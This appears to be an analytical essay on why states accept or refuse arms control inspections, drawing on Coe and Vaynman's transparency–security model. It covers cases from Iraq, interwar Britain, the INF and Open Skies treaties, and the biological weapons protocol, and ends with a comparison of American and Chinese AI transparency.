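If inspection raises the monitor's conflict value to 5, the left-hand side is 9.23 and the deal still holds. The monitor needs at least 5.74, because it could get that without a deal. The arming state could get about 4.14 by expelling the inspectors and arming. A division of 5.75 for the monitor and 4.25 for the arming state satisfies both and also deters secret cheating.

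If inspection raises the monitor's conflict value to 6, the left-hand side is 10.13 and the deal fails. The monitor will accept no less than 6, which leaves only 4 for the inspected state, and that state can get 4.14 by expelling the inspectors. Better detection would not help, because even inspectors certain to catch any cheating would leave the monitor just as tempted to attack.

Under the transparency–security trade-off, inspection must reveal enough to deter the arming state from cheating, but not so much that the monitor would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. In the example, the monitor reaches that limit when conflict is worth about 5.86 to it. The arming state's own loss, from 4 to 3, explains its fear but is not part of the second condition. The deal fails because the monitor cannot credibly promise to leave the information unused.

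### Refusing with nothing to hide

In the model, a state may turn inspectors away even when it has no secret arming to hide, because inspections would weaken it in a conflict. When there is no deal, both states already expect the arming state to arm. Coe and Vaynman write in their appendix that its refusal "has nothing to do with" concealing its arms.

The same reasoning applies to an innocent state, although the model doesn't quite describe one, since its arming state always tries to arm when there is no deal. A state that had given up its forbidden weapons might still turn inspectors away because they could map its air defences, which could lose it a war. Its rival could not tell from the refusal alone whether it was innocent.

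### What this means for a closed society

A closed society is at a disadvantage in two ways. Its rival is less likely to detect cheating from outside, so a deal is more likely to require inspection. Inspection also puts more of its secrets at risk, especially, as Coe and Vaynman argue, when those secrets are kept at the same site as the weapons the deal limits.

In the model, a new fact makes inspection more dangerous only if it would help the monitor in a conflict. Learning the sizes of 60 barracks might leave the value of a conflict to the monitor at 4, while finding one gap in the air defences could raise it to 6.

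Coe and Vaynman suggest that two open societies should find it easier to reach arms control agreements with each other than with closed ones. They leave this for others to test.

Coe and Vaynman's appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm and both admit inspectors. They find that a deal fails if the trade-off is too severe for either state. An open society that could safely admit any number of inspectors would still get no agreement if its rival could not safely admit enough of them.

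Equal exposure does not solve this problem, because each state could expel the other's inspectors before using what its own inspectors had learned. If each could get 6 that way, an agreement would have to give each at least 6, but there is only 10 to share. The extension doesn't require equal inspection, however. Each state needs to accept only enough to convince the other, which could be a lot for a closed society and very little for an open one.

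### Iraq and the inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It sent inspectors from a new body, UNSCOM, and from the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to the Arms Control Association, a US advocacy group, the Council tied the end of sanctions to Iraq's disarmament and placed the burden of proof on Iraq.

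Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to revive them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing the inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded, largely to stop the programmes Iraq had already suspended. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, obstructed inspections to protect himself. The United States was secretly helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed its own people in inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with plotters.

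In Iraq, the sites inspectors most needed to see were also the most dangerous for the regime to show them. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security organisation responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also guarded him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether accepting a request from the inspectors would endanger the regime.

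That pattern is strong evidence that fear for the regime influenced Iraq's behaviour. A government that was only hiding weapons would have had less reason to obstruct visits to places that had none. The recordings are also unusually direct evidence, since historians seldom hear a dictator discuss inspectors in private.

Iraq fits the model less well in other respects. The model assumes that both states know how much inspection would harm each of them, but American officials mostly did not realise how threatened Saddam felt, and they took his resistance as evidence of weapons. The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest number would not change their results much, but the United States went to war over weapons that Iraq did not have.

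Saddam may also have had simpler reasons to obstruct inspectors. According to a 2010 article in the Foreign Service Journal, a magazine for American diplomats, Iraq faced little more than continued sanctions and very limited strikes for holding inspectors up for an hour or two. The article also says Saddam thought the United States must already know the state of his weapons programmes. If so, he would have seen less need to prove that he had disarmed.

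Coe and Vaynman's strongest claim is that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003), published by the Middle East research group MERIP shortly before the invasion, points out that the Bush administration and Congress strongly backed removing Saddam, which was not the official policy of any other Security Council member. A government that wanted Saddam gone for other reasons might have gone to war even if inspectors had found nothing.

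MERIP also thought that the inspections had kept Iraq's weapons capacity acceptably low. Daryl Kimball says in the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq* that inspectors removed most of Iraq's banned capability without its full cooperation. The inspectors were therefore much better at disarming Iraq than at convincing Washington that they had.

### Britain's empty cupboard

Democracies, as well as dictatorships like Iraq, have refused inspection for fear of what it would reveal. Between the world wars, the great powers discussed limits on armies and air forces as well as on warships. They knew that inspectors could check such limits, because the Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919 and thought it had worked. France insisted on inspection in any wider agreement, but Britain resisted it.

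Inspection can reveal weaknesses that a country needs to keep secret. Coe and Vaynman quote British records from 1932, when the Admiralty, which ran the navy, warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and that Britain could accept this only while other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials similarly worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

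Britain had a free press and an elected parliament, but inspection still wasn't safe for it, because inspectors would have found a particular weakness it had kept secret.

British ministers also worried about how France would react. Under the Locarno treaty of 1925, Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that if the French saw the empty stores, they would conclude that the promise was worthless. Inspection could therefore have weakened Britain by discouraging an ally as well as by helping an enemy. The danger of discouraging an ally is slightly different from the one in the model, which has only two states.

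### The Cold War evidence

In 1951 the CIA studied what would happen if the United States and the Soviet Union let each other count and check their armed forces. According to Coe and Vaynman, it expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of American atomic research, about which Soviet intelligence then knew little. Because Soviet society was so closed, the United States would gain more than the Soviet Union from what inspectors picked up along the way about the economy, training and the quality of weapons. The CIA recommended keeping some American technical data out of inspectors' reach, although this would also limit what the United States learned.

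The Soviet Union usually refused inspection, but its attitude depended on what was at stake. It accepted inspectors under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which did not put its other military capabilities at risk. That same year, it told the United Nations that inspectors would have to see military sites before disarmament was complete, and that a rival could use what they learned against the host. It proposed increasing inspection in stages as the two sides disarmed. This reasoning is close to its earlier argument against Open Skies and fits the model well.

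Coe and Vaynman also compare negotiations that failed with similar ones that succeeded. In 1964 the United States proposed that both countries freeze their missiles and bombers at existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and American officials privately doubted that the United States could accept them either. In 1972 the two countries agreed in SALT I to limit missile launchers, and they checked compliance mainly by satellite. Coe and Vaynman conclude that better satellites had made inspectors unnecessary. The treaty limited silos and submarines, which satellites could count, but not the missiles inside them.

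Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the same change differently. They think improvements in satellites mattered less than the fact that Soviet nuclear missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s, both used the same boosters and launch sites, so even a clear photograph might not show which was which. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, while larger space rockets still took off from open pads.

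Either change would raise the chance of detecting cheating without inspectors, so the model is consistent with both. The shift in the military balance is a third possible explanation. In 1964 the Soviet Union had fewer missiles and bombers than the United States, and a freeze would have kept it behind. By the time of SALT I the two were roughly equal, which would have made a limit more attractive to Moscow regardless of what satellites could detect.

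The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 did include inspections. It banned a class of land-based missiles small and mobile enough to escape satellites. Negotiators designed narrower inspections that exposed fewer secrets, and Soviet leaders came to think they had exaggerated the danger of inspection. At an August 1986 meeting of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected to inspections of Soviet forces in Europe. He warned that visitors would see how weak and disorganised some divisions were, and "see all that shame". The political leaders overruled him.

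Coe and Vaynman take this as evidence that the trade-off had become mild, because inspection would embarrass Soviet officers without changing the military balance. But disorganised divisions are a military weakness too, much like Britain's empty stores, and Coe and Vaynman treat the British weakness as a serious danger but the Soviet one as minor. Leaders in the two countries may simply have judged similar risks differently. If so, it will be hard to tell in advance when a trade-off is too severe for a deal, and the theory will explain past negotiations better than it predicts new ones.

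The cases show that governments often worried about what inspectors would learn, and that this sometimes stopped them from agreeing. They don't show how often it was the main reason governments failed to agree. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, which shows that the cases were important but not that the trade-off caused the spending.

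### When civilian and military technology look alike

A state's politics and the technology being inspected both affect what inspectors might discover. Vaynman and Volpe examine technologies with both military and civilian uses, asking whether an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If the two versions look alike, a rival needs closer inspection to detect cheating. Inspectors are also more likely to learn about things the agreement does not cover when the technology is widely used.

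| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognise | Few obstacles, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspection, as with warships |
| Military version hard to recognise | States may accept close inspection, as with nuclear technology | "Dead zone", as with cyber weapons |

Close inspection of nuclear sites can be safe for the inspected country because most of these sites are separate from its conventional forces, so inspectors learn little about its tanks or aircraft. Inspectors are needed because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, and satellite images alone cannot establish which it is doing.

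In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but they raised no wider military danger. They also saw that inspection could show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviet Union less reason to attack.

The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it. The Soviet Union asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban, while the United States insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. By then armed forces and businesses depended on satellites for many purposes, and the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures needed to verify a ban could create "an unacceptable risk".

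Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies, which they counted as 29 cases because some changed category over time. Only five cases fell in the dead zone, and just one of those produced an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. The pattern supports their theory, but it is not a very strict test because there are so few cases and the researchers assigned the categories themselves.

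Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall in the dead zone as well. Military and civilian AI systems will probably look alike from the outside, so inspectors would need access to their inner workings. Armed forces and companies are likely to use AI for so many things that even a limited look at an algorithm could reveal a good deal about other weapons or products. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think that efforts to control military AI face "insurmountable challenges". They suggest that states limit what they do with AI instead, since a rival can observe the effects of an action without seeing the code behind it. However, the rival would discover a violation only after the damage was done.

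This forecast goes beyond their evidence, because they left out technologies such as electricity that only improve other weapons, and they describe AI as a similar enabling technology. Their reasoning is still useful because it identifies a danger that does not depend on how open a society is. A country that uses the same AI systems throughout its economy and armed forces could lose a lot from inspection even if it has a free press.

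### Politics and the pursuit of superiority

Some scholars argue that arms control is rare because domestic hardliners can block an agreement by insisting that the other side will cheat. Coe and Vaynman reply that if inspection carried no risk, both governments could accept as much of it as the most suspicious hardliner wanted.

This works for hardliners who sincerely want better verification, but others may demand inspection because they expect the other side to refuse it. Coe and Vaynman themselves report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe at home, confident that the Soviet Union would say no. In such cases, an argument about inspection may hide a decision not to have any agreement.

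Another explanation is that governments avoid arms control because they hope to stay ahead, or accept it only where their rival leads. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government seeking superiority should prefer an agreement that preserves its lead to an expensive race. The weaker state would have to accept staying behind, which it can do in their model because both states agree on how a conflict would turn out and can bargain accordingly. Real governments may disagree about who would win an arms race, and each may think it has more to gain by continuing the race.

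Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when political upheaval, such as a change of leader or public unrest, makes a rival harder to predict. States that had trusted each other informally may then want a written agreement with light monitoring, in case things change. States that had expected each other to cheat may decide to try cooperating, but only with intensive monitoring.

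In the second case, inspection can become acceptable even though it reveals as much as before. If a government is 90 percent sure that its rival will cheat, it may see little point in exposing its secrets for an agreement. If a new leader makes the chance look closer to 50 percent, the same exposure may be worth the risk. Vaynman still regards the exposure of information as a real drawback of monitoring, so the argument extends the earlier model more than it replaces it.

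The INF Treaty is one of Vaynman's main cases. In September 1987, President Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel to discuss the remaining disputes and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. Vaynman thinks doubts like these probably helped produce the treaty, though she acknowledges few precise accounts exist of what Soviet leaders were thinking. The treaty's inspections were also safer than those in earlier proposals, and Soviet leaders had become less worried about military embarrassment. These explanations are compatible, and we can't tell from one treaty how much each mattered.

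## Why did the United States later resist inspection itself?

For thirty years the United States asked for inspections that the Soviet Union refused. In 1987, during the INF Treaty negotiations, Soviet leaders began to agree, and American officials had to decide whether they really wanted Soviet inspectors in their own factories. They found the decision difficult, which would be surprising if an open society always gained from mutual inspection. In later negotiations they sometimes refused inspections altogether.

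### What changed in Moscow

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in March 1985, wanted to slow the arms race and needed agreements that Washington would sign. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century and said the Soviet Union would accept on-site inspection. His government first had to act on that statement in Stockholm, where 35 states, including the United States, Canada and nearly all of Europe, were negotiating ways to make a surprise attack in Europe less likely. The Politburo overruled Marshal Akhromeev's objections to inspection, then sent him to Stockholm to announce that the Soviet Union would accept it.

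Under the Stockholm agreement of September 1986, a state that doubted whether another was reporting its military exercises properly could demand an inspection, and the other state could not refuse. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, and inspectors could not enter certain sensitive places. In the first inspection, in August 1987, American officers observed a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

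The Stockholm agreement covered Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals. It opened the most heavily armed part of the Soviet Union to inspection, but on the American side only the forces stationed in Europe. This suited the United States very well, but it did not show whether Americans would accept inspectors at home.

The INF talks concerned missiles that the two countries had based in Europe and elsewhere. Gorbachev had at first refused to settle these separately from long-range weapons and missile defence, but on 25 February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to drop this condition. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents, Yakovlev's main argument was about American politics. He argued that Reagan was weak after the Iran-Contra scandal, so only a major Soviet initiative could produce a treaty before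 he left office. Yakovlev also thought that the necessary concessions would not harm Soviet security. The Politburo agreed to drop the condition the next day.

The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. But the American missiles could reach Soviet territory from Europe within minutes, while the Soviet ones posed no comparable threat to the American mainland. The National Security Archive considers this the reason the Soviet military supported the treaty, despite objections to some of the cuts. Gorbachev told the Politburo in July that even unequal reductions were worthwhile if they cleared Europe of nuclear weapons.

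Inspection could still harm the Soviet Union, whose society was still much more closed than American society. But Soviet leaders now wanted the benefits of an agreement enough to give up secrets for them.

### "When it comes home to roost"

In March 1987 the United States proposed the strictest inspection plan it had ever offered. Each side would station inspectors at the other's missile plants and could visit any other suspected site at short notice. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*, the host would have no right to refuse. An official told the newspaper that the Soviets could in principle demand to see CIA headquarters, but the Americans would then ask to see KGB headquarters. He expected both sides to show restraint.

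Other Americans were already uneasy. Secretary of State George Shultz told reporters that verification was easy to talk about, "but when it comes home to roost, it is a different matter". The Los Angeles Times (1987) pointed out that Reagan had promised to reduce Soviet spying and might now have to admit Soviet inspectors to secret installations in Southern California. Senator Pete Wilson of California said inspection would be "a hellish problem", though he thought it was necessary.

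When Shultz raised verification in Moscow in April, Gorbachev offered a system that, according to the National Security Archive's reading of the Soviet record, went further than the United States was ready to go.

By the summer the plan had divided the American government. Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, told reporters on 5 August that parts of the intelligence community wanted exemptions from surprise inspections. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1987), the options under study included making visits at two hours' notice and stationing six teams of 100 inspectors each in the other country.

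In the last week of August, American negotiators in Geneva presented a much weaker inspection plan, which Reagan had approved over the weekend, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*. It withdrew the demand for inspectors at missile plants and sharply limited visits to suspected sites. Time called the turnaround extraordinary for a president who, like other conservatives, had always insisted on the strictest verification. The final treaty allowed inspectors at one plant in each country but gave neither side the right to search undeclared sites.

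| | American proposal, March 1987 | American proposal, August 1987 | Treaty, December 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors living at missile plants | Yes | No | At one plant in each country |
| Visits to undeclared sites under suspicion | Anywhere, with no refusal | Far fewer | None |

### Was it fear of spying?

The Reagan administration denied that it had softened its position on verification. In July the Soviet Union had agreed to eliminate the missiles everywhere, whereas earlier drafts would have let each side keep 100 warheads. A State Department spokeswoman cited in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* said that cheating would now be harder because the whole supporting infrastructure would disappear too.

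This argument is reasonable because under a complete ban, any missile found after the deadline is a violation. If a country may keep some missiles, an inspector who finds one has to work out whether it is legal. A ban on flight tests also makes a hidden force less reliable over time.

But there is good evidence that American officials were also protecting their own secrets. In March 1988 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which advised the president on arms control, gave senators a classified account of the decision, *Overview of the INF Negotiations*. It explained that any inspection rights would be reciprocal, so the government had weighed the value of searching suspected Soviet sites against the disadvantage of giving the Soviets access to "sensitive facilities or privately owned property" in the United States. The government decided that something short of "anywhere, anytime" inspection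 would better serve American interests.

The problem that the broader inspections were meant to solve, hidden Soviet missiles, also remained. Carlucci said in August that "we don't know how many hidden missiles" the Soviet Union might have. When the Senate considered the treaty, officials conceded that nobody could guarantee that the Soviets would not hide one. According to a text in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, only inspection anywhere and at any time, with no right of refusal, could have given much stronger assurance. But it was not in American interests to give Soviet inspectors that right, according to the same text.

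The complete ban alone is an even weaker explanation for the decision to forgo inspectors at the plants. On 5 August, Carlucci had said that the Soviet Union seemed to be making its new long-range SS-25 missile in the same plant as the SS-20, the main missile the treaty would ban, and that he thought this made on-site inspection especially important. Three weeks later, the United States proposed to do without inspectors at the plants.

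In October the Soviet Union disclosed that the first stages of the two missiles looked so alike from the outside that an inspector could not easily tell them apart. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Soviets then proposed that Americans monitor the plant at Votkinsk. In return, the United States let the Soviets monitor a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made stages for its Pershing II missile.

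A senior American official told the story differently in the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* (1987). He said the Soviets had thought the Americans were bluffing and would drop their demand rather than let Soviet inspectors into American plants, but "they gave in in the end". He was speaking anonymously and had an interest in claiming a success, so the agency's account of who made the proposal is probably more reliable. But both accounts suggest that Soviet negotiators had noticed the Americans' discomfort.

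### Where Washington kept pressing

The American retreat did not extend to the sites each side had declared, where the United States wanted more intrusive inspection than the Soviet Union did. Soviet negotiators initially thought inspectors should count the missiles their hosts showed them. The Americans insisted on looking into any building or container large enough to hold a missile or one of its stages, and on giving only a few hours' notice. They largely got this visitor-chosen inspection instead of the host-chosen disclosure the Soviet Union had proposed.

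The National Security Archive therefore overstates the connection when it describes the treaty's inspections as based on the "any time and place" proposal of March. Gorbachev's willingness did surprise the Americans, as the Archive says, but his negotiators still argued over the details. Because Washington withdrew the broadest version of the plan, nobody found out whether Moscow would have gone through with it.

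The Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door* reported that American inspectors visiting one or two buildings on a large declared site would watch the others for signs of banned work as they crossed the base. Soviet inspectors could do the same in the United States, so American officials preferred a fixed list of sites. They could prepare those sites and keep the rest of the country closed to inspectors.

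Some Americans had doubted for years that inspecting the Soviet Union was worth the trouble. In an August 1985 note to the heads of the CIA, an agency official asked why the United States would want any agreement that depended on inspecting a huge country so "neurotic about secrecy and deception" (CIA, 1985). In the same file, an officer proposed admitting Soviet inspectors without asking for the same right in return. That would have directly tested the idea that an open society has little to lose from inspection, but the United States never tried it.

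William Webster, the CIA director, gave another reason for doubt in April 1989. He told reporters that the Soviet Union had "that whole wasteland" in which to hide sites and weapons, while inspectors could search the United States more easily (Ottaway, 1989, *CIA Warns of Arms Verification Scheme*, Washington Post). In the example of the 100 facts, thorough inspection brought both sides to the same level of knowledge, but Webster doubted that it would in practice. Even with equal rights to search, Soviet inspectors might end up fairly sure about the United States, while American inspectors remained unsure what the Soviet Union had hidden.

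### Counting the INF inspections

Inspections began on 1 July 1988, a month after the treaty entered into force. By late July, American teams had completed about 50 inspections in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet teams had completed 13 in the United States and Western Europe. These figures come from Roland Lajoie, the American general who ran the inspections, and appear in a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. By mid-August the American total had reached 108.

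Both sides had equal inspection rights, but the imbalance arose because the Soviet Union had more missiles at many more sites. In the first months, each side checked the other's declared sites. The number of later inspections to watch missiles being destroyed also depended on how many missiles each side had to destroy. For surprise visits to declared sites, the treaty allowed each side 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five, a total of up to 185 before inspections ended on 31 May 2001.

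More inspections do not necessarily bring more information, since an American counting missiles at a tenth similar base may have learned little new. Still, the United States probably learned more than the Soviet Union did, because it had known less at the start. A few years before the inspections began, an American would have needed a spy to examine a Soviet missile closely. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie recalls that his team had complete access when it went to Kapustin Yar, a Soviet test site, to watch the first Soviet missile being destroyed.

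The INF Treaty supports a modest version of the claim that the more open side gains. The United States learned a great deal and got rid of missiles that threatened its allies. But it secured those gains partly by refusing the inspections that would have revealed the most about both sides.

### Company secrets and the biological weapons protocol

Private property, which had worried American officials in 1987, became a larger obstacle when negotiators turned to biology. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but included no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale. In 1995 the member states began negotiating a protocol to make compliance easier to check. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages that would require states to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to some of them, and allow investigations when another state suspected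 a violation.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations in Geneva that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He argued that it would give little confidence that states were obeying the ban, and that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The other governments decided they could not usefully go on without the Americans, and the negotiations collapsed.

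Company secrets were a serious concern because the United States had the world's leading biotechnology and drug industries. A drug company may spend years developing a strain of bacteria, and a competitor that obtains a tiny sample can grow as much as it likes. Knowing the temperature of a fermentation tank or the layout of a production line could also save a rival a lot of work. American drug companies therefore opposed routine visits, although most would accept an investigation where there was evidence of wrongdoing.

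Mahley's other, equally important objection to the draft was that visits might seldom catch violators. The equipment that makes vaccines can also make germ weapons, and a plant can destroy a culture before inspectors arrive. If visits seldom worked, even a small risk to honest companies might not be justified. The draft's supporters replied that hosts could restrict what visitors saw, and that a modest chance of catching a violator was better than none. The American objections were in some tension, since every restriction that protected a company's secrets also made the visits less useful for catching violations.

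The American government also had its own secrets to protect. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly researched defences against germ weapons. In one project, they had built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment to see how easily others could do it. The government said the work was defensive and legal, but inspectors from another country might not have agreed. Commercial secrecy was a real reason for the American decision, but the government's own secrets also made it a convenient one to give in public.

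The chemical industry had reacted differently. Its main American trade association helped design the inspections under the treaty banning chemical weapons and supported the treaty, which the United States joined in 1997. Chemical companies make some banned substances or their ingredients in large quantities, so inspectors can check much of what they need to without learning exactly how a company makes its most profitable products. Even so, Congress barred inspectors' samples from leaving the country for analysis and allowed the president to refuse an inspection that threatened national security, although the United States had complained for decades about the Soviet Union keeping a right of refusal.

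### Who gained from the Open Skies Treaty?

President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's proposal for observation flights in May 1989, and 25 countries signed the Open Skies Treaty in March 1992. The Soviet Union had agreed only in November 1991 that flights could cover all of its territory.

By then the United States had less to gain from flights. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence and Security Implications of the Treaty on Open Skies* (1993) concluded that the treaty would not bring the United States "significant information gains". The committee found that such gains might once have been an American aim, but the negotiators had not achieved them. The chief American negotiator testified that the treaty would mainly benefit the many members that had no satellites.

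The limits on cameras explain part of this. Both sides agreed that photographs should be sharp enough to tell a tank from a truck, which meant a resolution of about 30 centimetres, but not sharp enough to identify the model of tank. Soviet officers knew that American satellites already took better pictures, but they objected to giving equally good ones to every other member of the treaty. They also insisted on less detailed infrared images, arguing that sharper ones would help an enemy plan an attack.

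The United States also limited inspection to protect a secret of its own, its advanced technology. Members had to be able to buy any sensor the treaty allowed, and the Americans did not want to sell them advanced technology, so they wanted only low-quality radar on the aircraft. A Pentagon agency then had to develop a radar that was reliable but no better than the treaty permitted. This limit also reduced what American flights could discover.

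The committee also expected the United States to lose "little or no" sensitive defence information beyond what it was willing to reveal. Russia had its own satellites, and visiting countries had to give several days' notice of a flight, so a base could move equipment indoors first. The committee was less certain about ordinary businesses. The Defense Department had a programme to warn military contractors about flights, but no agency had clear responsibility for warning anyone else. The senators thought the low-resolution cameras were unlikely to expose a trade secret, but asked the government to prepare companies.

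The first allocation of flights reflected what each country wanted to see:

| Country flown over | Flights assigned for the first period | Who would make them |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and Belarus | 28 | Several members, including 8 flights by the United States |
| United States | 4 | Russia and Belarus |

Each could eventually have received up to 42 flights a year. No other member asked to fly over the United States, and the NATO countries informally agreed not to fly over one another. The committee advised the United States not to use its full allowance after the first year or two unless the flights were proving useful.

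The flights began in 2002. By 2019 the United States had flown over Russia nearly 200 times, and Russia had flown over the United States about 70 times. American allies had made several hundred more flights over Russia and usually shared what they collected. The American side gained far more, at least by number of flights.

American complaints still grew. The Congressional Research Service (2019) notes that analysts in 1992 saw few risks because Russian satellites could collect more detailed information than the aircraft. Later, military and intelligence officials warned that improved cameras made the flights more useful to Russia. They worried that Russia was photographing American infrastructure to choose targets, a fear similar to the one the Soviet government had claimed to have in 1957.

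The treaty's defenders replied that it had never been mainly a source of intelligence for Washington. Shultz argued that for most members the flights were "their only means of alleviating security concerns through timely overhead imagery", and that a better-informed Europe was less likely to stumble into a crisis that would involve the United States. The Heritage Foundation (2020), a conservative research institute, records that the US Air Force was still praising the programme in 2018. Defenders also pointed out that the limit on image resolution still applied to the new digital cameras and that anyone could now buy satellite photographs of similar quality.

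This reply about cameras is quite strong. Russia may have found the flights useful, particularly because an aircraft can fly under clouds that block a satellite's view, but the Trump administration published little evidence that the flights gave Russia an important new ability to attack the United States. American officials had a better case when they complained that Russia was not complying with the treaty. Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic Sea, and refused to allow others near its border with Georgia.

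The administration announced on 21 May 2020 that it would leave the treaty, citing the Russian restrictions and the use of flights for targeting. The withdrawal took effect on 22 November. Ten European governments said they regretted the decision although they shared American concerns about Russia's behaviour. Russia left in December 2021.

By leaving Open Skies, the United States gave up pictures that the Senate committee had noted in 1993 it could show to other countries and sometimes to the public. Its satellites could not easily replace them, because governments often keep satellite photographs secret to avoid revealing how good their cameras are. Eisenhower had lacked pictures he could share when his secret U-2 photographs disproved the bomber gap.

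### What decides the gain

These negotiations do not fit the rule that the open side always gains. The INF inspections gave the United States facts that satellites could not, such as what was inside a closed missile canister. Open Skies mostly gave it worse pictures than it already had. Flights were worth less to the United States in 1992 than in 1955, partly because Russia was more open than the Soviet Union had been, but probably more because of American satellites. A poorer neighbour with no satellites could still learn a lot from the same photographs.

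An open society's losses from inspection depend partly on where it keeps its secrets. A government can protect secrets on military bases relatively easily because it owns the bases, can limit inspections to listed sites and can accept the remaining risk on behalf of the whole country. Companies own their secrets and may lose money if an inspector learns them, even if the inspection benefits national security. In a democracy, they can lobby against an agreement or challenge it in court. A rival can learn a great deal about politics and military budgets from a free press, but very little about how a drug company grows its bacteria or how an AI company trains its models.

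An open country can therefore have more to lose from inspection than a closed one if its companies lead in the technology being inspected. The chemical weapons treaty suggests that countries can still agree to inspections if inspectors can check what they need to without seeing what companies most want to hide. American negotiators did not believe anyone had found a way to do that in biology.

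## How open are American and Chinese AI development?

The Cold War comparison, with China in the place of the Soviet Union, may not fit AI. China has no free press, and its government has a lot of control over what Chinese companies publish. But Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security, charges that American AI firms are the opaque ones.

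Openness about AI is uneven, much as it was about battleships and aircraft between the world wars. The table shows roughly what a foreign analyst can learn about AI in each country without its government's consent.

| | American AI | Chinese AI |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and technical reports | Plenty of general research, but little on how the leading companies build their best models | Often detailed accounts of a model's design and training |
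| Model weights | Some models, seldom a company's best | Many of the leading models |
| Safety tests | Long reports from some companies, almost nothing from others | Few company reports, but detailed government guidelines |
| Incidents | Company statements, victims' accounts and press reports | Little, apart from what foreign testers find |
| Company accounts | Detailed for listed companies, sparse for private ones | Much the same |
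| Data centres | Location, size and often the owner | Location and size, but less about owners and chips |
| Military projects | Published strategies and press investigations | Official statements and some procurement notices |

### How companies describe their models

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report omitted the model's size and the compute used to train it. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, disclosed much more about its V3 model in December 2024. It described the design in detail and reported that training took about 2.8 million hours of processing on Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour.

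That figure was easy to misread because it covered only the final training run. DeepSeek's report said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. A foreign engineer could estimate the cost of repeating the run, but a foreign government still didn't know how many chips DeepSeek owned or how much it had spent in total.

Some American companies have disclosed less over time. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, then its flagship model. Google took so long to publish its report on Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers asked whether it was keeping its public commitments.

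Chinese analysts can also learn a lot from what Americans write about AI in general. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* followed the reception in China of four essays, including "The Adolescence of Technology" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. All four appeared to be freely accessible on the mainland, and Amodei's probably had more than a million readers there. Such an essay shows how the head of a leading company thinks about the AI race, though it doesn't reveal any code.

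Chinese executives also speak in public. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". These remarks are as public as Amodei's essay. But far more Chinese analysts read English than American analysts read Chinese, so the United States may know less about Chinese AI than it could.

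### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have tried to measure how much AI companies disclose. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company one point for each of 100 items on which it publishes enough information. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 34 items cover the data, labour, compute and other inputs used to build a model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about misuse.

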